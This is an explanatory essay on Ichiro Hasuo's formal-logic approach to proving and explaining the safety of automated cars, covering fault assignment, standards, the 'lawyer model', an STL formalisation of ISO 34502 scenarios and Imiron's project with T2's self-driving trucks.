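On their NII poster, Hasuo and colleagues write that developers have to make a car safe, and also explain why it is safe and convince people to accept it. A company could put a proved guard in every car it sells and still fail to persuade others that the cars are safe.

In his 2024 slides on software for manufacturing, Hasuo contrasts explainable safety with "black-box safety", where a company says its product is safe but outsiders cannot see why. That makes it hard for them to criticise the claim, improve on it or work out who is responsible when something goes wrong. He thinks most current safety claims are like this, especially those about new technology from American companies. In JST's *自動運転車の安全性の数学的証明に挑戦* (2024), a Japanese magazine interview, he says that safety assurance never ends, because technology and society keep changing.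 He cares about having an argument that everyone can accept at the time.

Hasuo's complaint that carmakers cannot judge their liability without an agreed standard is becoming outdated. Japan's transport ministry reports that WP.29, the United Nations forum for vehicle regulations, agreed an international standard for Level 3 and Level 4 automated driving in June 2026. A Level 3 car may prompt a human to take over, while a Level 4 car needs no human driver within its ODD. The ministry expects the standard to take effect around January 2027.

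The standard requires a car to be at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver. The manufacturer must submit a safety case and monitor its cars after they go on sale. Engineers still have to turn "competent and careful" into something they can check, such as a distance or a braking rate. A proved rule could be one of the arguments in the safety case, but approval to sell a car does not by itself determine who pays after a crash.

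### Who broke the rule?

The conditional safety lemma implies that in any collision, at least one car broke a rule. In the *Kagaku* essay, Hasuo concludes from this that investigators can identify that car and hold it responsible.

Suppose two cars are travelling at 30 m/s on an expressway and the rear car hits the one in front. With the braking limits used earlier, the rear car needed a gap of 79.1 m. If its records show a gap of 60 m, it broke its rule. The new international standard requires automated cars to record how their systems operate, which should make such checks easier.

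Hiroaki Takada told NII Today that the idea sounded like "road traffic law written in the language of mathematics". He pointed out that the law does not define safe deceleration for a car that has to stop at the roadside. A proved definition would make things much clearer for the engineers who design these systems.

Legal fault is harder to settle. Suppose instead that the rear car was 85 m behind and braked as its rule required, but the front car braked at 10 m/s², above the 8 m/s² limit the proof assumed. In the worst case the cars collide, and by elimination the front car broke a rule. But its driver may have braked that hard because a child ran into the road, and few people would blame her.

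Both cars can also break a rule in the same crash. If the rear car was only 75 m behind and the front car braked at 10 m/s², either breach alone would have been enough to cause a collision in the worst case. Each driver can truthfully say that obeying the rule themselves would not have prevented the crash. The lemma shows that somebody broke a rule, but a court would still have to decide how to divide the blame.

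### Standards and insurance

Hasuo also wants regulators and standards bodies to use the rules before any crash happens. A carmaker would have to show that its cars comply before selling them. His example is the work on IEEE 2846, a standard from an international engineering association on the assumptions about other road users used in safety models. Rules suit this purpose because an engineer can apply them to any make of car by changing only the values for acceleration and braking.

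Hasuo expects insurers to benefit too, since a car that follows proved rules should carry less risk and so have a lower premium. That is plausible, but insurers would still need accident statistics to set the premium, because a proof doesn't show how often claims occur or how much they cost.

### Drivers who ignore the rules

A carmaker can put a guard only in its own cars. In his article on the industrial uses of logic, Hasuo replies that the rules for other cars follow naturally from traffic law and driving customs, and that another driver who breaks them and causes an accident is responsible. He expects many readers to find this answer too blunt.

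He defends it by pointing out that roads were never designed to prevent every accident. To ensure that he could never fall asleep drunk on a road, he writes, society would have to enclose it with iron bars, like the tracks of the Yurikamome, a train line on Tokyo's waterfront. The Yurikamome can run without drivers because it has that protection. By letting people and cars share ordinary roads, society has already accepted some accidents.

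This is a good answer to anyone who demands zero accidents, but it does not show how many accidents are acceptable. People may also tolerate fewer deaths from machines than from human drivers. And knowing who was at fault does not protect the man asleep on the road. A car that can see him and has room to stop should stop, no matter who is to blame.

Besides relying on blame, Hasuo's team uses graceful degradation, which lets a car fall back to a weaker guarantee when other drivers break the stronger rules. But the guarantees in the shoulder example concern other cars, so pedestrians and cyclists need their own rules. Takada says the technology still faces many hurdles to widespread use because cars share roads with pedestrians and cyclists.

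Drivers' violations accounted for about 96% of Japan's fatal accidents in 2024, according to *自動運転を巡る動きについて* ("Developments in Automated Driving"), a presentation by the country's transport ministry. This figure does not measure how often Hasuo's assumption fails, because breaking traffic law is not always the same as breaking an RSS rule. But it does suggest that a theorem about traffic that follows the rules leaves out many fatal situations. The assumption would become more realistic if automated cars replaced many of the drivers who break the law.

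The team has made a game in which the player drives the other cars and tries to stop a self-driving car from reaching its place on the shoulder. The JST interviewer watched a recording in which the car stopped safely in the right place despite all the interference. The poster invites visitors to be mean to a car that has been proved safe and see whether they can make it crash.

The game lets people explore the guarantee without reading any logic. However, Hasuo writes that no car can avoid a collision when hostile cars are chasing it, so the game presumably limits what players can do. The recording also makes the guarantee look stronger than it is, because the theorem does not ensure that the car will reach the shoulder if other cars change speed. A visitor who decides that the car is safe after failing ten times to cause a crash has relied on testing rather than proof.

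### The lawyer model

Few passengers will read a proof, so Hasuo proposes what he calls the lawyer model, after the way people rely on lawyers to handle legal documents they could not write themselves. In the slides, a specialist talks to the people who need a system, writes their requirements as a formal specification, and keeps it up to date. Software uses pictures to show these people what the formulas mean.

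Hasuo presents the lawyer model as a compromise. People who discuss requirements in ordinary language waste time on misunderstandings. His ultimate goal is for all of them to use formal specifications directly, which would avoid this, but they would first have to learn how. The lawyer model also costs money, but companies can adopt it now.

The JST interview applies the model to society as a whole. Mathematical specialists confirm that a proof is correct, carmakers and regulators certify the product on that basis, and users trust the certificate. For most users, this shifts trust to experts more than it explains why the product is safe. The comparison is also weak because a lawyer works for the client, whereas the specialist would probably be hired by the carmaker, and nobody would represent the passenger.

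People can check the work of experts who write safety proofs more easily than that of most other experts. Hasuo's slides describe the proofs as "checkable by the public", since a computer can easily check a finished proof even though finding one is hard. An insurer or a victim's family could hire a second specialist to run the check and question the assumptions, but only if the carmaker publishes the safety rule and its proof, by choice or because a regulator requires it.

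The assumptions are also the part of a proof that ordinary people can most easily discuss. In the *Kagaku* essay, Hasuo calls a proof an important medium for explanation and debate in society's endless work on safety, because it records exactly what the argument relies on. For example, a local resident can ask why the proof assumes that no car brakes harder than 8 m/s². People can then debate whether assuming a higher limit would add enough protection to justify the extra road space, without having to follow the proof.

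Hasuo's idea of using proofs to keep AI under human control also depends on having a list of assumptions that the public can discuss. A company cannot provide that list if it cannot say what its system must never do.

### Writing down only the requirement

Engineers can get some of these benefits without proving anything. In the slides, Hasuo distinguishes heavyweight methods, which need a mathematical model of the whole car, from lightweight ones, which need only a formal statement of the requirement. Building a model can take months, while his examples of formal requirements are one to about fifty lines long.

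His team tried the lighter approach on ISO 34502, an international standard that grew out of work by Japan's carmakers and lists dangerous situations for automated cars. The standard describes these situations in English, and NII's *Mathematical Formulation of ISO 34502 Hazardous Scenarios for Automated Driving Systems* (2024) gives "forcible lane change" as a phrase that readers can interpret in different ways. The team, which included researchers from Mitsubishi Electric, translated 24 of the situations into signal temporal logic (STL), a language for describing how quantities change over time. Each of eight traffic situations appears three times, on a main road, where roads merge and where they divide.

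In the fourth scenario, a car ahead slows down on a main road. The formula for it is true when all of these conditions hold:

| Part of the formula | Condition |
|---|---|
| Safe start | There has been no danger for some time |
| Road | The cars are on a main road |
| Starting position | The other car is ahead, in the same lane or the next one |
| Tested car | It keeps its lane until danger arises |
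| Other car | It slows down until danger arises |

The last two conditions use STL's "until" operator. "P until Q" means Q becomes true at some point and P is true at every moment before then. The team defined danger using the RSS safe distance, so the formula can detect a dangerous moment even if no crash follows.

Suppose two cars in the same lane have been travelling safely at 30 m/s, 85 m apart. The front car then slows at 2 m/s² while the rear car keeps its speed. With the earlier braking limits, the required gap starts at 79.1 m but grows as the front car slows, because the front car can then stop in a shorter distance. After about 0.73 seconds, the actual and required gaps are both about 84.5 m. From then on the gap is too short, so the recording matches the scenario.

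Software can search driving records for every event that matches a formula, which the user writes in fewer than ten lines. In his slides, Hasuo compares tens of hours of manual inspection or one-off programming with an automatic search that handles 100,000 events a second. Engineers can then look at how the car responded in each case.

Everyone who uses the formula means the same thing by the scenario, but the formula does not show that the car will respond well. Somebody also has to judge whether the formula matches what the standard's writers intended. The researchers checked this with an interactive tool that displays a formula's meaning, but no proof can settle the question, because the standard is written in English. In a statement with the announcement, Hasuo says that requirements "act as contracts with society", and that formulating them mathematically is therefore very important.

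Hasuo made a similar point at the final event of SAKURA, a Japanese project on automated-driving safety. His homepage lists the talk as "Towards Explainable Safety of Automated Driving: Safety Techniques from Mathematical Logic".

### Imiron and the T2 trucks

Hasuo has a commercial interest in whether regulators accept these arguments, because his startup, Imiron, sells the kind of specialist work that the lawyer model requires. That is a reason to look for independent evidence for his claims that proofs will win public trust or save companies money. It doesn't affect whether a proof is correct, which a computer can check.

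One such test began in August 2025, when T2 and Imiron announced a joint project to help T2's self-driving trucks gain Level 4 approval in Japan. T2, a Tokyo company, wants to carry long-distance freight without drivers. It has to explain the safety of its trucks to the transport ministry in a limited number of pages, but its evidence is a vast amount of driving data. T2 supplies the routes and driving scenarios, such as merging near toll gates. Imiron turns them into precise rules, uses GA-RSS to prove the rules safe, and organises the reasons into an argument that others can follow.

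The companies call this Japan's first use of formal safety arguments in real operations. They write that the method can show logically that a truck is "necessarily safe" (translated), but this description leaves out the conditions the theorem depends on.

The companies do not appear to have published a result. T2's *国内初 「関東ー関西間の1日1往復」を実証* (2026), a February press release about a trial of daily round trips between the Tokyo and Osaka regions, still listed Level 4 service as a goal for the 2027 financial year. *Japanese self-driving start-up T2 raises US$31m in fresh funds* (Leggett, 2026) reported in July that T2 still aimed to launch in 2027. T2 has kept formal verification in its plans, according to JSAE's *Level 4 Automated Driving Technology to Achieve Line-Haul Transport Services* (2026), an exhibition page that lists it alongside simulation, remote monitoring and backup systems. Even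 if the trucks gain approval, outsiders will not be able to tell how much the proofs contributed unless T2 or the ministry publishes the safety case.

Imiron announced in June 2026 that it had raised a further 140 million yen in a round led by DG Daiwa Ventures, according to PR Times' *Imiron, Developer of Infrastructure to Ensure Safety for Autonomous Driving* (2026). It plans to spend the money on hiring engineers and developing SpecForge, its verification platform. raising.fi's *Imiron's Latest Funding Round* (2026) describes SpecForge as a tool for turning vague requirements into formal specifications that can also monitor a system while it runs. Imiron is aiming it at robots and medical devices as well as cars.
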